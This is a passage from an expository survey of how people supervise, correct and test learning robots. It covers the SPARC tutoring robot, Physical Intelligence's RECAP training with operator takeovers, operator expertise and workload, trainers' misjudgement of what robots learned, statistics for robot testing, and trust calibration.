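Because the robot carries out its proposals by default, the supervisor doesn't have to press a button to approve each good one. But the robot also acts when she is tired, has looked away or hasn't made up her mind. Suppose it makes four unsuitable proposals a minute, the rate at which she answered "wait" in the log, and a tired supervisor misses one in ten. Over four rounds of two minutes, about three unsuitable actions would reach the child. In this game, those would usually be an undeserved "well done" or an unnecessary reminder of the rules, but a badly timed remark in therapy could do more damage.

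If an uncancelled proposal counts as approval and the supervisor fails to cancel an unsuitable action, the algorithm stores that action with a reward of +1 and becomes more likely to propose it in similar situations. This gives her more to cancel when she is already struggling to keep up. Good proposals carry a different risk, because after a long run of them a supervisor has less reason to read each one and may miss the rare bad one. The study didn't test either effect, since its supervisor watched one child at a time and cancelled freely.

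A designer could reverse the default, so that the robot drops any proposal the supervisor doesn't confirm. The robot would then say less when the supervisor was distracted. That would have done little harm in this game, because children with the passive robot learned just as much, but it would be a worse default for a robot that has to warn someone of a danger. Another option is to keep automatic execution for harmless actions, such as encouragement, and require confirmation for the rest.

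The algorithm could also let an uncancelled proposal go ahead but store +1 only when the supervisor confirms it. Attentive supervisors would have to press more often to teach the same amount, but the algorithm would no longer record inattention as approval.

Senft and colleagues recommend giving supervisors more control over the teaching, including settings of the learning algorithm. A setting for how often the robot makes proposals would address the supervisor's main difficulty. She wrote after the sixth session that she had allowed few proposals because she wanted to slow the game down, and cancelling them one at a time was laborious.

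### One supervisor's habits

Using one supervisor gave all 25 children in the supervised group a consistent style of help, but it doesn't show how much the method depends on the trainer. The study provides reasonable evidence about how children respond to this robot, but its evidence about how supervisors respond to SPARC comes from one person. Senft and colleagues call for a repeat with other supervisors.

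Another supervisor might trust the robot sooner and let most proposals through. The number of inputs would then fall as the researchers predicted, but partly because the supervisor was checking less. A stricter supervisor might cancel so many proposals that the robot rarely made any. The robot's policy would also depend on who trained it. A supervisor who often moved animals away from unsuitable food would have taught it a kind of hint that this robot hardly used.

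It is also unclear what would happen if two teachers shared a robot. Suppose one congratulates a child after every meal and the other only after a difficult one. The algorithm stores both teachers' examples together and follows the one closest to the current situation, so the robot might switch between the two styles. Cobot's designers avoided this by having it learn separately from each user.

Senft and colleagues present robot tutors as a way to give pupils individual help when classes are large and budgets small. But during training, SPARC needs an adult to watch one child's game almost continuously, which a teacher with a whole class to look after can't do. Three hours of supervision would be reasonable if the robot then worked alone, but if each new game or group of pupils needs fresh supervision, the teacher might spend the time better with the children.

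## Robots corrected at work: espresso, laundry and box assembly

The robot tutor's supervisor could cancel an action before the robot carried it out. Operators of robots that handle objects usually step in after a mistake has begun and correct it by remote control. The company Physical Intelligence used such corrections to train robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues describe the method in *π∗0.6* (2025) and call it RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies" (RL is reinforcement learning). They published a revised version at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026.

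### Turning pictures and instructions into movements

RECAP produced π∗0.6 (read "pi-star 0.6"), a vision-language-action model. Such a model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "make me an espresso", and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots.

The robot in these experiments has three cameras and two six-jointed arms, each with a gripper. The model sets the positions of the joints and grippers 50 times a second. It also generates a short text naming the next part of the task, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and bases its movements on that text. Physical Intelligence first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and several kinds of robot.

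### Why demonstrations aren't enough

Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a web page for general readers, explains why a robot that only copies people can do a task but not reliably. Its model, like any other, makes small mistakes, such as closing the gripper in slightly the wrong place. The robot is then in a situation slightly different from those in its demonstrations, which makes it more likely to make another, bigger mistake.

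Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step. If it recovers from every mistake immediately, it spends an average of one step per attempt off course. If it has no example of how to recover and stays off course after its first mistake, the average is about 368 steps.

Skilled demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from mistakes, but corrections supply them. When a robot's own policy leads to a bad grasp, an operator who takes over shows the robot how to recover from it. HG-DAgger, a 2019 algorithm, trains a policy to imitate such takeovers and lets the person decide when to step in.

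Learning by imitating corrections depends on the operator's timing and skill. It also does little to teach a robot to work slightly faster or more smoothly, because the operator has no obvious mistake to correct.

In 2024, Luo, Xu and colleagues combined takeovers with reinforcement learning in a system called HIL-SERL, which they published in *Science Robotics* the following year. It stores the operator's movements and the robot's own, and learns from both using a reward for the task. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) notes that this approach assumes little about how people intervene. A clumsy correction does limited harm, since the learner can still find a movement that earns more reward. *ROVE* (2026), a later project on humanoid robots, credits the combination of demonstrations and live corrections with substantially faster learning.

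### From one label to a mark on every movement

RECAP applies the same combination to a much larger model, but trains it in rounds instead of continuously:

1. Operators demonstrate the task, and the company trains the model on these recordings.
2. The robot attempts the task many times. It does some attempts alone, while in others an expert operator watches and takes over when it makes a mistake.
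3. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. A second neural network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain before the task is finished.
5. A program uses these predictions to mark each of the robot's movements as positive or negative.
6. The model trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with the mark as an extra line of text.

The team can then repeat the process from the second step. Each round starts from the model as it was before it learned the task, because the researchers found that this kept errors from building up across rounds.

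The value function learns from a simple reward. The robot loses one point for each step and a large number of points if it fails. If it is going to succeed, its future rewards therefore add up to minus the number of steps it still needs. A situation that often leads to failure has a much lower value.

To judge a movement, the program calculates its advantage. This compares the result with the prediction, like δ for the prosthetic arm, but over many steps and without discounting:

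A = rewards received on the way + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose the value function predicts 120 remaining steps, and 30 steps later it predicts 100. The two values are −120 and −100, and the 30 steps cost 30 points, so

A = −30 + (−100) − (−120) = −10

The robot took 30 steps to get 20 steps closer to finishing, 10 more than expected, so its advantage was −10. If it had taken only 12 steps, the advantage would have been +8. During training on a particular task, the program makes this comparison over 50 steps.

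Amin and colleagues generally set the advantage threshold for each task so that about 40% of the data from the robot's latest attempts count as positive. If that puts the threshold at −15, a movement with an advantage of −10 still counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they counted only about 10% as positive, because the demonstrations had already produced a reliable but slow policy, and a strict threshold favours the fastest movements.

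In this method, the value function does most of the credit assignment. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter (the handle with the basket for ground coffee) at a bad angle and later can't insert it. The person labelling the attempt records only that it failed. If similar grasps have often led to failure, the predicted value drops at the grasp, and the program can mark the grasp as negative instead of the insertion. People who marked recordings in DeepMind's virtual playroom had to find such moments themselves.

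When the robot works, the model always receives the text "Advantage: positive", so it produces the kind of movement that had this label in training. Amin and colleagues compared this method with two established ways of using advantages, on the same data from the T-shirt task. Both established methods led to far fewer successful folds per hour.

### Corrections always count as good

RECAP labels every movement the operator makes during a takeover as good, and uses the value function to label only the robot's own movements in the same attempt. The model may therefore learn from one recording that the robot's grasp was bad and that the operator's correction was good.

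That makes sense if the operator is an expert, but it also gives a positive mark to a poor correction. Suppose an operator fumbles for 90 steps while the predicted number of steps remaining falls from 120 to 100. The advantage would be −90 − 100 + 120 = −70. If the robot had made the same movements on its own, they would almost certainly have earned a negative mark.

In the 2026 version, Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators can't guarantee the best possible behaviour and that a takeover can disrupt the task. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. For the rest, they rely on the robot's own attempts. The value function could judge corrections too, but they leave testing this for later work.

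### Results on five tasks

Most of the results compare the final model with an earlier version that had been trained on demonstrations of the task but had not yet learned from its own attempts. Throughput is the number of successful attempts per hour, so it combines speed and reliability. A robot that makes 20 attempts an hour and succeeds in 80% of them has a throughput of 16.

| Task | What counts as success | Attempts used for training | Result |
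|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Take one item from a basket, fold it and stack it within 200 seconds | 300 autonomous in each of two rounds | Throughput up by 50%, success above 90% |
| Diverse laundry | Fold and stack an item within 500 seconds; 11 types in training, button-up shirts in the test | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
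| T-shirt with collar up | Fold a flat shirt with the collar centred and facing up within 200 seconds | 600 in each of two rounds | 97% success |
| Double espresso | Grind, tamp, extract and serve within 200 seconds, without spilling coffee or dropping the portafilter | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success above 90% |
| Box assembly | Fold, label and stack a flat cardboard box within 600 seconds | 600 autonomous, 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput fell, then doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

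Amin and colleagues show most of the rates before and after training only in charts, and describe the changes as ratios. Diverse laundry was the only task category whose final success rate stayed below the 90% range. In box assembly, most of the remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

The company's two accounts of the espresso task conflict. According to the web page, the success rate more than doubled, but the paper reports that failures fell by about half. If the robot ended with a 92% success rate, more than doubling means it started below 46%, with failures falling from over 54% to 8%. Halving the failures would raise success only from about 84% to 92%. The two accounts may use different starting points, but the paper's claim is safer to rely on.

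The data counts are also inconsistent. The main text presents the collar task as learned entirely from the robot's own attempts, but an appendix to the 2025 version lists about 1,000 autonomous attempts and 658 with corrections. The same appendix describes the 600 uncorrected box recordings as demonstrations.

These results are good evidence that RECAP improves on demonstrations alone, but they don't show how much the takeovers contributed. The robot got 50% faster at folding T-shirts and shorts without any takeovers. By then it was working at close to the operator's speed, which made it hard for anyone to correct. When Amin and colleagues left out the autonomous attempts on this task, the result got worse. They report that a mixture of autonomous attempts and takeovers generally works best, but there is no matching test on espresso or boxes that leaves out only the takeovers, which probably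 mattered more on those tasks.

Physical Intelligence also tested its own system, with policies it had built, tasks it had chosen and time limits it had set. Human raters judged each attempt against set criteria, such as the quality of a fold. This makes the success rates less arbitrary, but an independent test would be stronger evidence. The measured results also come from the same settings where the researchers collected each policy's training data, so a success rate above 90% at one espresso machine doesn't predict how the robot would do in another café.

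### Thirteen hours of espresso

Amin and colleagues also ran the robots for much longer than a single test. One made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded laundry for over two hours without interruption in a home that was new to it. According to the web page, the espresso run lasted from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, which is 18 hours, so the 13 hours may leave out breaks. The page also lists 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in the new home and 59 boxes that a factory used to package chocolates.

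The laundry run is better evidence that the robot can cope with change, because both the room and the clothes were unfamiliar. The espresso run shows that the equipment and the policy could keep working for most of a day. Neither account includes the number of failed attempts during these runs, so a café owner can't judge from them how far to rely on the robot.

### People still step in at the warehouse

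In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) published reports from two companies that use its models with paying customers. Both companies use π0.6, the model that π∗0.6 builds on, after ordinary training on demonstrations, so their results don't show how well RECAP works.

Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. One of them worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when the model had trouble. If the figure is a share of working time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra uses the interventions that fix customers' orders as new data to train its next model.

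The other company, Weave, folds laundry at a laundromat in San Francisco, and its remote specialists take over when a fold isn't presentable. Weave reports that when Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the model's early training, interventions per load fell by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. Both companies wrote their own accounts, which appear on their supplier's website.

### People take over when progress stalls

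Since corrections serve as training data, their timing matters. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They trained an expert policy for each task and used its value function to judge what the robot was doing when someone took over.

The robot's latest movement was, on average, about as good just before a person took over as at other times, but the estimated value had stopped rising or begun to fall over the stretch leading up to the takeover. People apparently responded to a lack of progress over time rather than to a single bad movement.

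The operator may therefore take over well after the mistake. A further experiment with four people compared methods, and one that penalises the moments just before a takeover failed to learn within the practice allowed.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) treats late takeovers as a separate learning problem. While the person delays, the robot's errors can compound and take it farther from its training data. In the paper's model, the operator still steps in immediately after a critical error.

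The people in the first experiment also corrected the robot less well than RECAP assumes. By the expert policy's estimates, their corrections were worse than both the expert's own movements and ordinary human demonstrations. Some may have followed a different plan, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had been learning to grasp it from the right. Either plan can work, but a robot that copies a mix of both may not carry out either properly. However, the experiment involved eight people correcting a robot in simulation, and Physical Intelligence's expert operators may do better.

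Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat corrections as suggestions. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the learner a small bonus for the operator's movements, which encourages it to try similar ones. The task reward then determines whether it keeps using them. The bonus has less influence as takeovers become rarer.

An ordinary reinforcement learner would also credit whatever had led to the takeover, and could learn to get stuck because getting stuck brings a bonus. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping a second value function that excludes the bonus and using it to estimate what will follow each movement.

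Q-OIL, tested on a physical robot arm with one human operator, reached success rates 10 to 50% higher than the comparison methods on three tasks, with almost 30% less human effort. After the researchers also used it to improve a vision-language-action model, the robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. The robot also poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten attempts, compared with three of ten, but with so few attempts this difference could easily be due to chance.

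In the experiment with four people, HIL-SERL's approach needed more corrections than the researchers' own method and failed to learn in the short practice period. It might have matched their method with more time.

### Skill changes when people help and how well

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some experience with robots or AI, and five had substantial experience. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened. They could intervene once per tunnel, by placing a point on the map for the robot to drive to. This guided the robot rather than correcting it, and the robot didn't learn from it.

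Novices intervened earlier than the other two groups. Experienced operators waited longer to see whether the robot would recover, and pointed it away from the obstacle more reliably. The robot explored more of the tunnel with their help than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference to the area it covered. In one tunnel, where the robot had little difficulty until near the end, it did better without human help.

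The novices weren't aware of this. They rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for the middle group, although eight people's ratings were missing. A system that gave more weight to confident operators would have wrongly favoured the novices.

The differences between groups are less certain than the published statistics suggest. Only five operators were experienced, so one or two unusual people could have changed the result. The main tests also appear to treat the 108 interventions as if each came from a different person, although each person made four.

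Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help instead of leaving them to notice that it needed some, and novices felt this most strongly. Asking for help would let people watch the robot less, if it can tell when it is stuck.

Operators also differ in how much they intervene when their corrections do train the robot. In *I3L* (2026), three people with different amounts of experience each corrected a robot arm that was learning to hang up a mug, over three rounds of 25 attempts. In the first round, they controlled the robot for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time. Over all three rounds, the shares were 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%. If the rounds were about equally long, the averages for the last two were roughly 10%, 13% and 14%, so the operator who had intervened most at first ended up close to the others.

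The robot probably needed less help as it learned, but the operators may also have become quicker at correcting it or more willing to let it keep trying on its own. The share of time under human control doesn't show which of these changes occurred.

Part of the skill is in taking control. *ROVE* cites evidence that a mismatch at the moment a person takes over can make the robot's hand jump and spoil what follows. It therefore assumes that corrections of a humanoid robot vary in quality. According to *HELP* (2026), training a skilled operator often takes weeks or months. To insert a test tube, for example, the operator must learn to lift the arm high enough to clear the hole and to slow down for the final movement.

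### How many robots can one person supervise?

If a robot needs help only occasionally, one operator could serve several. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the load from tests of a single robot, by multiplying the number of robots N by the share of time each one needs help:

load = N × (time spent intervening / time the robot runs)

On a test-tube task, people intervened for 42 of the 1,365 seconds the robot ran. Ten such robots would keep one operator busy about 31% of the time (10 × 42 / 1,365). The same calculation for the easiest of the four tasks gives 8.5%.

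These averages don't show that several robots may need help at once. If each of the ten needs it 3.1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at the same time about 4% of the time. That seems manageable if a waiting robot can safely pause, but not if it is holding something that might spill. The formula also counts only the time spent intervening, not the effort of noticing that a robot needs help.

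*HELP* gives these jobs to different people, usually two for every twelve robots. One only controls robots remotely. The other walks the floor, watches the robots, resets their tasks and presses a key on a portable keyboard to hand a struggling robot over to the first. This lets the remote operator concentrate on making good corrections, but the floor operator has to watch all twelve robots while also doing the resets.

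People spend time on resets and labels even when they make no corrections. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), one person ran three robot stations and spent about ten seconds per attempt resetting the scene and scoring the result. The robots were only being tested, so this figure includes no corrections. RECAP also depends on people for resets and labels.

*GURU* (2026) cites a 2023 military field study in which Adams and colleagues found that one person could supervise 100 air and ground robots, but that the measured workload repeatedly crossed a threshold for overload. Directing a swarm differs from rescuing a robot arm mid-task, so the number doesn't transfer directly. But an overloaded operator of robot arms would probably take over later and more hastily, and RECAP would mark those corrections as positive too.

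## Do trainers know what they have taught?

An operator who corrects a robot can see which mistakes they fixed, but not what the robot learned. *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010) compared what trainers believed their robot had learned with what it had actually learned. Nine people taught Simon, a humanoid robot, to recognise four arrangements of coloured paper shapes, such as a "snowman" with a small circle above a large one. Each person then estimated how well Simon would recognise each arrangement. One person was confident that Simon had learned all four perfectly, and was right. The other eight people's estimates were unrelated to what Simon had learned. Some rated an arrangement as half learned when Simon had learned it perfectly.

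Trainers who underestimate what a robot has learned waste time on lessons it doesn't need, while those who overestimate it stop too early. Designers can help by making the robot show during training what it has learned. Someone can also test the robot afterwards.

### Gestures that most trainers misread

Simon kept a list of every description that fitted the examples so far. If a trainer shows a small red circle as an example of "red", the word could refer to its colour, size, shape or any combination of these. A small green circle labelled "not red" then rules out every description that doesn't mention colour. For seven of the nine trainers, Simon used gestures to request the examples on which its remaining descriptions disagreed most.

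Simon couldn't speak in this experiment. To request a new piece, it pointed at the one to be replaced, looked at a group of shapes on the table and lit up its ears in the colour of the new piece. Five of the seven trainers didn't understand these requests. Red ears, for example, could look like anger.

The two trainers who understood the gestures took about 20 minutes on average, and Simon's accuracy was 94%. The five who misread them took 32 minutes, and the two who saw no such gestures took 25. Simon's accuracy with these two groups was between 70% and 80%. Nine people are too few for a reliable comparison, but unclear signals may be worse than none. Chao and colleagues think that the trainers who saw no such gestures worked through the combinations systematically, while the confused ones relied on Simon to keep track and repeated examples it had already learned.

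### Showing uncertainty or success

Li and colleagues tried simpler displays with more people in 2013. Fifty-one people used a website to train TAMER agents to play Tetris, as often as they liked over seven days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three interfaces. One showed a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty about each placement, another showed a bar chart of the lines it had cleared in each game, and the third had no chart.

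The agent's uncertainty depended on how much the current board differed from boards on which the trainer had already given feedback:

U = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the three most similar of those boards. If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, the uncertainty is 3.2. Once the trainer gives feedback, the current board becomes the most similar one, at a distance of 0, so the distances are 0, 2 and 4 and the uncertainty falls to 1.2. The bar shrinks by the same amount whether the trainer sends praise or punishment, and whether or not the judgement is right.

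| | No chart | Uncertainty chart | Performance chart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trainers | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Training time, compared with no chart | – | 128% more | 220% more |
| Pieces placed during training | – | 274% more | 565% more |
| Feedback given | – | 390% more | 165% more |
| Lines per game after training | 926.5 | 645.1 | 1,241.8 |

Both charts led people to train for longer and give more feedback, although the evidence for longer training is weaker for the uncertainty chart. The trainers who gave the most feedback ended up with the worst agents on average. (All of these agents used 46 features of the board instead of the 22 in Knox and Stone's first Tetris study, so the scores of the two studies aren't comparable.)

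According to the study's abstract, the performance chart improved the agents, but the differences in the last row could easily be due to chance. The experiment provides stronger evidence that nearly five times as much feedback did not produce a clear improvement. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which agents were designed to play worse whenever feedback became rare. These agents' trainers gave feedback more often, but the agents performed worse than ordinary TAMER agents.

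Li and colleagues explain their results with the management saying "you get what you measure". People who saw the uncertainty chart may have tried to shrink the bars instead of improving the agent's play. They gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many with the highest stacks in the middle, which the researchers think taught the agent little. Within this group, trainers who gave more focused feedback had better agents. But the researchers found these patterns after seeing the scores, so the patterns make the explanation plausible but don't test it.

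The group with the performance chart spent much of its extra time watching. Based on the averages in the table, these trainers gave about 40% as much feedback per piece as the group without a chart. They also let the pieces fall about twice as fast. Their chart showed how well the agent had played so far, but not which situations it handled badly. The researchers didn't test whether either chart helped people predict what their agent would do.

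### A robot that shows its best guess

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, measured what trainers knew. In their two studies, people taught a learner to sort objects into three bins by showing it where each object belonged. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape.

When the trainer picked an object, the learner indicated the bin it expected before the object moved there. Suppose the learner gives a 70% probability to the rule "nearest bin" and 30% to "same shape". If the trainer picks a round object that is nearest to bin 1, but the round bin is bin 3, the learner indicates bin 1. It moves at 70% of its top speed to show how sure it is. The trainer can see that it hasn't yet learned the shape rule. If the nearest bin were also the round one, both rules would predict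 the same bin, and the trainer couldn't tell from the guess which rule the learner had adopted.

The researchers asked each trainer how well the learner understood each rule, converted the answer to a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted the learner's actual performance. A trainer who rates the learner's understanding at 0.9 when its performance is 0.5 has overestimated it by 0.4.

In the online study, 87 people taught an animated learner, first without these guesses and then with them. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three learners:

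| Learner | Effect of guesses on trainers' estimates | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| No initial preference between rules | More accurate for both rings | No difference |
| Strong initial preference for the nearest bin | No clear change | Better |
| Unable to use shape | More accurate for the outer ring | Worse |

When the learner that preferred the nearest bin guessed wrong, people showed it more objects from the outer ring, and it learned more. They did the same with the learner that couldn't use shape, but no number of examples could teach it the outer-ring rule. People kept trying for longer than they had without the guesses, until they realised that it couldn't learn the rule. Although this learner performed worse, its trainers understood its limits better.

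The other study had 17 students work with a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. The PR2 turned its head towards the bin it predicted for the object. Nobody told the students what this meant, and only nine worked it out. The rest thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding to show it had understood. Almost nobody noticed that the head turned at varying speeds.

With the nine students who understood, the PR2 learned more when it used its gaze, but their estimates of its ability improved only for the inner ring. The other eight showed none of these benefits. Thomaz's earlier experiment with gaze in Sophie's Kitchen had a different purpose, since Sophie looked at objects it might use itself.

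In both of Huang and colleagues' studies, the round without guesses always came first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The researchers chose this order because people could otherwise have used what the guesses taught them about the learner in the round without guesses. They also gave the online participants a practice task. The eight students who misread the gaze had as much practice as the others but didn't improve, which suggests that practice isn't the whole explanation. But students who worked out what the gaze meant may also have been quicker to learn how to teach.

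Designers could avoid much of the confusion by telling people what the robot's signals mean. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* suggests trying this with gaze, and Chao and colleagues planned to let Simon speak or move the pieces itself.

### Comparing ways to teach

A trainer who knows what the robot has learned may still have no easy way to show it the rest. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of demonstrating a task: moving the robot by hand, steering it with a joystick and directing it with hand gestures. Eight people gave demonstrations, and the robot then replayed what each person had taught.

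Moving the robot by hand gave the shortest demonstrations and the lowest workload. It also led to the most successful replays on tasks where the robot had to hold an object at the right angle or press it against something. The joystick worked best for picking up a peg. Hand gestures were less reliable overall but sometimes did about as well as moving the robot by hand. The ranking is tentative because only eight people took part, but it suggests that the best interface depends on the task.

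A learner can also perform what it has learned while explaining it, so that the trainer can find mistakes. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) tested such a system with 20 people, who taught and corrected it with their own narrated demonstrations. All of them found the system's demonstrations easy to understand, and 18 found it easy to correct. After feedback, which most people gave in a single round, the learned programs were 16.68% more complete on average. Most people evidently found real gaps. But the ease ratings don't show how many mistakes remained, because a person can understand an explanation and still not notice what is missing from it.

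*How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstration?*, by Sakr, Zhang and colleagues, proposes using a measure of uncertainty to guide people towards more useful demonstrations. If this guidance directs people to particular examples, it differs from Li and colleagues' chart, which gave them a number to reduce. Showing trainers the robot's camera image could also help, because they could see when an object is hidden from the robot. Knox's alarm alerted trainers to one such problem, a lost marker.

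### Why a good training session proves little

By the end of a session, the trainer may have watched the robot succeed many times. These successes show that it can do the task, but they don't reliably predict how often it will succeed for someone else.

The trainer chooses the situations the robot faces during training. Someone who teaches a robot to pick up mugs may always put the mug within easy reach, with its handle towards the gripper. The trainer also adapts to the robot, often without noticing. If the robot tends to miss mugs near the edge of the table, the trainer may start putting them closer to the middle. The success rate then rises even if the robot learns nothing, and it falls again when a new person uses the robot.

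Trainers also tend to stop when things are going well. Suppose a trainer decides to finish after five successes in a row, and the robot succeeds 70% of the time without improving at all. The expected number of attempts until the first run of five is

(1 − 0.7⁵) / (0.3 × 0.7⁵) ≈ 16.5

The trainer will therefore see a perfect final run after about 16 or 17 attempts on average, although the robot still fails three times in ten.

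A fair test starts after training ends, with learning switched off. Someone other than the trainer should choose the situations, preferably before seeing how the robot performs. The number of attempts should also be fixed in advance, because a tester who can stop at any time may stop after a lucky run, as the trainer did.

### How many successes are enough?

Suppose the robot passes 20 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)²⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

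(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A robot that fails about one time in seven would still pass such a test 5% of the time, so 20 perfect trials can't exclude that failure rate at 95% confidence. The same calculation gives the limits for longer tests:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
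| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For larger numbers of trials, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If the robot fails once, the tester needs about 473 trials in total to exclude a failure rate above 1%. With the 200 seconds that Physical Intelligence allowed for making an espresso, 300 attempts could take almost 17 hours, not counting cleanup and resetting.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the robot will face. Repeating the same trial doesn't satisfy this. Suppose a robot always picks up opaque mugs and always drops glass ones. A tester who tries 20 opaque mugs 15 times each will record 300 successes and learn nothing about glass. Even if the tester had picked the 20 mugs at random, the test would be only about as informative as 20 trials, because the result depends only on the mug. The upper limit would then be 14% instead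 of 1%.

Comparing two policies can also take many trials. If one succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts and the other in 12, the difference could easily be chance. If their true success rates were 75% and 60%, a tester would need about 150 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

### Blind tests and changed conditions

A large test can still be misleading if the tester treats the policies differently. Someone who expects the new policy to be better may lay the shirt out more neatly for it or score a crooked fold more generously. In a blind test, the people who reset the scene and score the result don't know which policy is running.

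Drawing the policy at random before each attempt spreads any changes over the day across both policies. If the old policy runs in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, better light or a slightly shifted camera could explain the difference in results. The Toyota Research Institute compared robot policies in blind, randomised trials in 2025. The CoSpar researchers took similar precautions on a small scale in their blind rankings of exoskeleton gaits.

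Testers should also vary the conditions, for example by moving the object, dimming the lights or using an unfamiliar object, and report the results for each condition separately. Suppose a robot succeeds 98% of the time in normal light and 40% in dim light, and only one trial in 20 takes place in dim light. Its overall success rate is about 95%, and someone who saw only that figure wouldn't know that the robot fails more often than not in dim light.

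The test also needs a measure of success that isn't open to the same mistake the trainer made. The people who approved the simulated hand's false grasp, for example, would probably have approved it again in a test that used the same camera.

When testers find a failure, the trainer will want to train the robot on it. The testers then need new situations, because success on the old ones may only show that the robot learned those particular cases.

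### Trusting robots too much or too little

Most people who use a robot never see its test results, so they have to judge it from experience. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how reliable the robot is. Someone who trusts a robot too much may leave it alone when it needs help, and someone who trusts it too little may keep interrupting it when it is working well.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, studied both mistakes with a physical robot arm. Sixty people each watched the arm try to put coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times, and could push it towards the right hole. The researchers told them that the arm was learning from their corrections, but it followed a fixed plan. Without help, the plan would have succeeded in 75% of the trials for half of the people and 25% for the other half.

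People missed 11.3% of the worse robot's failures but only 2.8% of the better one's. The researchers had expected the reverse, because they thought people would trust the better robot. People also corrected 9.8% of the better robot's movements that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% of the worse one's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the better robot to a higher standard and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt until it was clearly about to fail.

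These figures can also be used to estimate how often a learner would be wrong to treat silence as approval. In 64 trials, the worse robot was going to fail 48 times and succeed 16 times. At the average rates, a person would leave about 5.4 failures and 15.7 successes uncorrected, so about 26% of the uncorrected trials would be failures. For the better robot, the same calculation gives about 0.4 failures and 43.3 successes, or 1%.

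Wang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that silence is a less reliable sign of approval for the better robot. They report that 7.1% of the better robot's uncorrected trials were failures, compared with 4.1% of the worse robot's. But these percentages are inconsistent with the rates of missed and unnecessary corrections they report, so the conclusion is doubtful.

The experiment may also underestimate how easily people come to trust a good robot too much. Even the better robot was going to fail in one trial out of four, and people had nothing to do but watch it. A supervisor who has other work and has seen one failure in 300 attempts may pay much less attention.

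*Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) had people rate their trust before and after working with a robot that made either few or many errors. Trust rose overall, but the error rate alone made no significant difference. Trust rose most for a machine-like robot that made few errors and a human-like one that made many. The study was small and may have missed a moderate effect of errors, but it suggests that appearance can influence how people interpret a robot's errors.

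By contrast, *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors* found that even a small error by a robot could badly damage its teacher's trust. Bigger errors did more damage in the experiment, which had 139 participants. If one small error makes a trainer give up on a robot that is right 99% of the time, the trainer trusts it too little.

Robots can also regain trust without becoming more reliable. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked people's trust in a robot during tasks modelled on construction work. Trust rose quickly after success and fell sharply after failure, then partly recovered when the robot responded to an error with expressive behaviour. On information tasks, trust recovered more when the robot gave evidence, such as a photo of the workspace or a confidence score. Users can check a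 photo to see whether the robot is right this time, but they can't judge its next attempt from an apologetic face.

### Does training a robot change how much people trust it?

In interviews for *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017), 22% of participants said that teaching or programming the robot themselves would make them trust it more. This was only their opinion, since they hadn't taught or programmed it.

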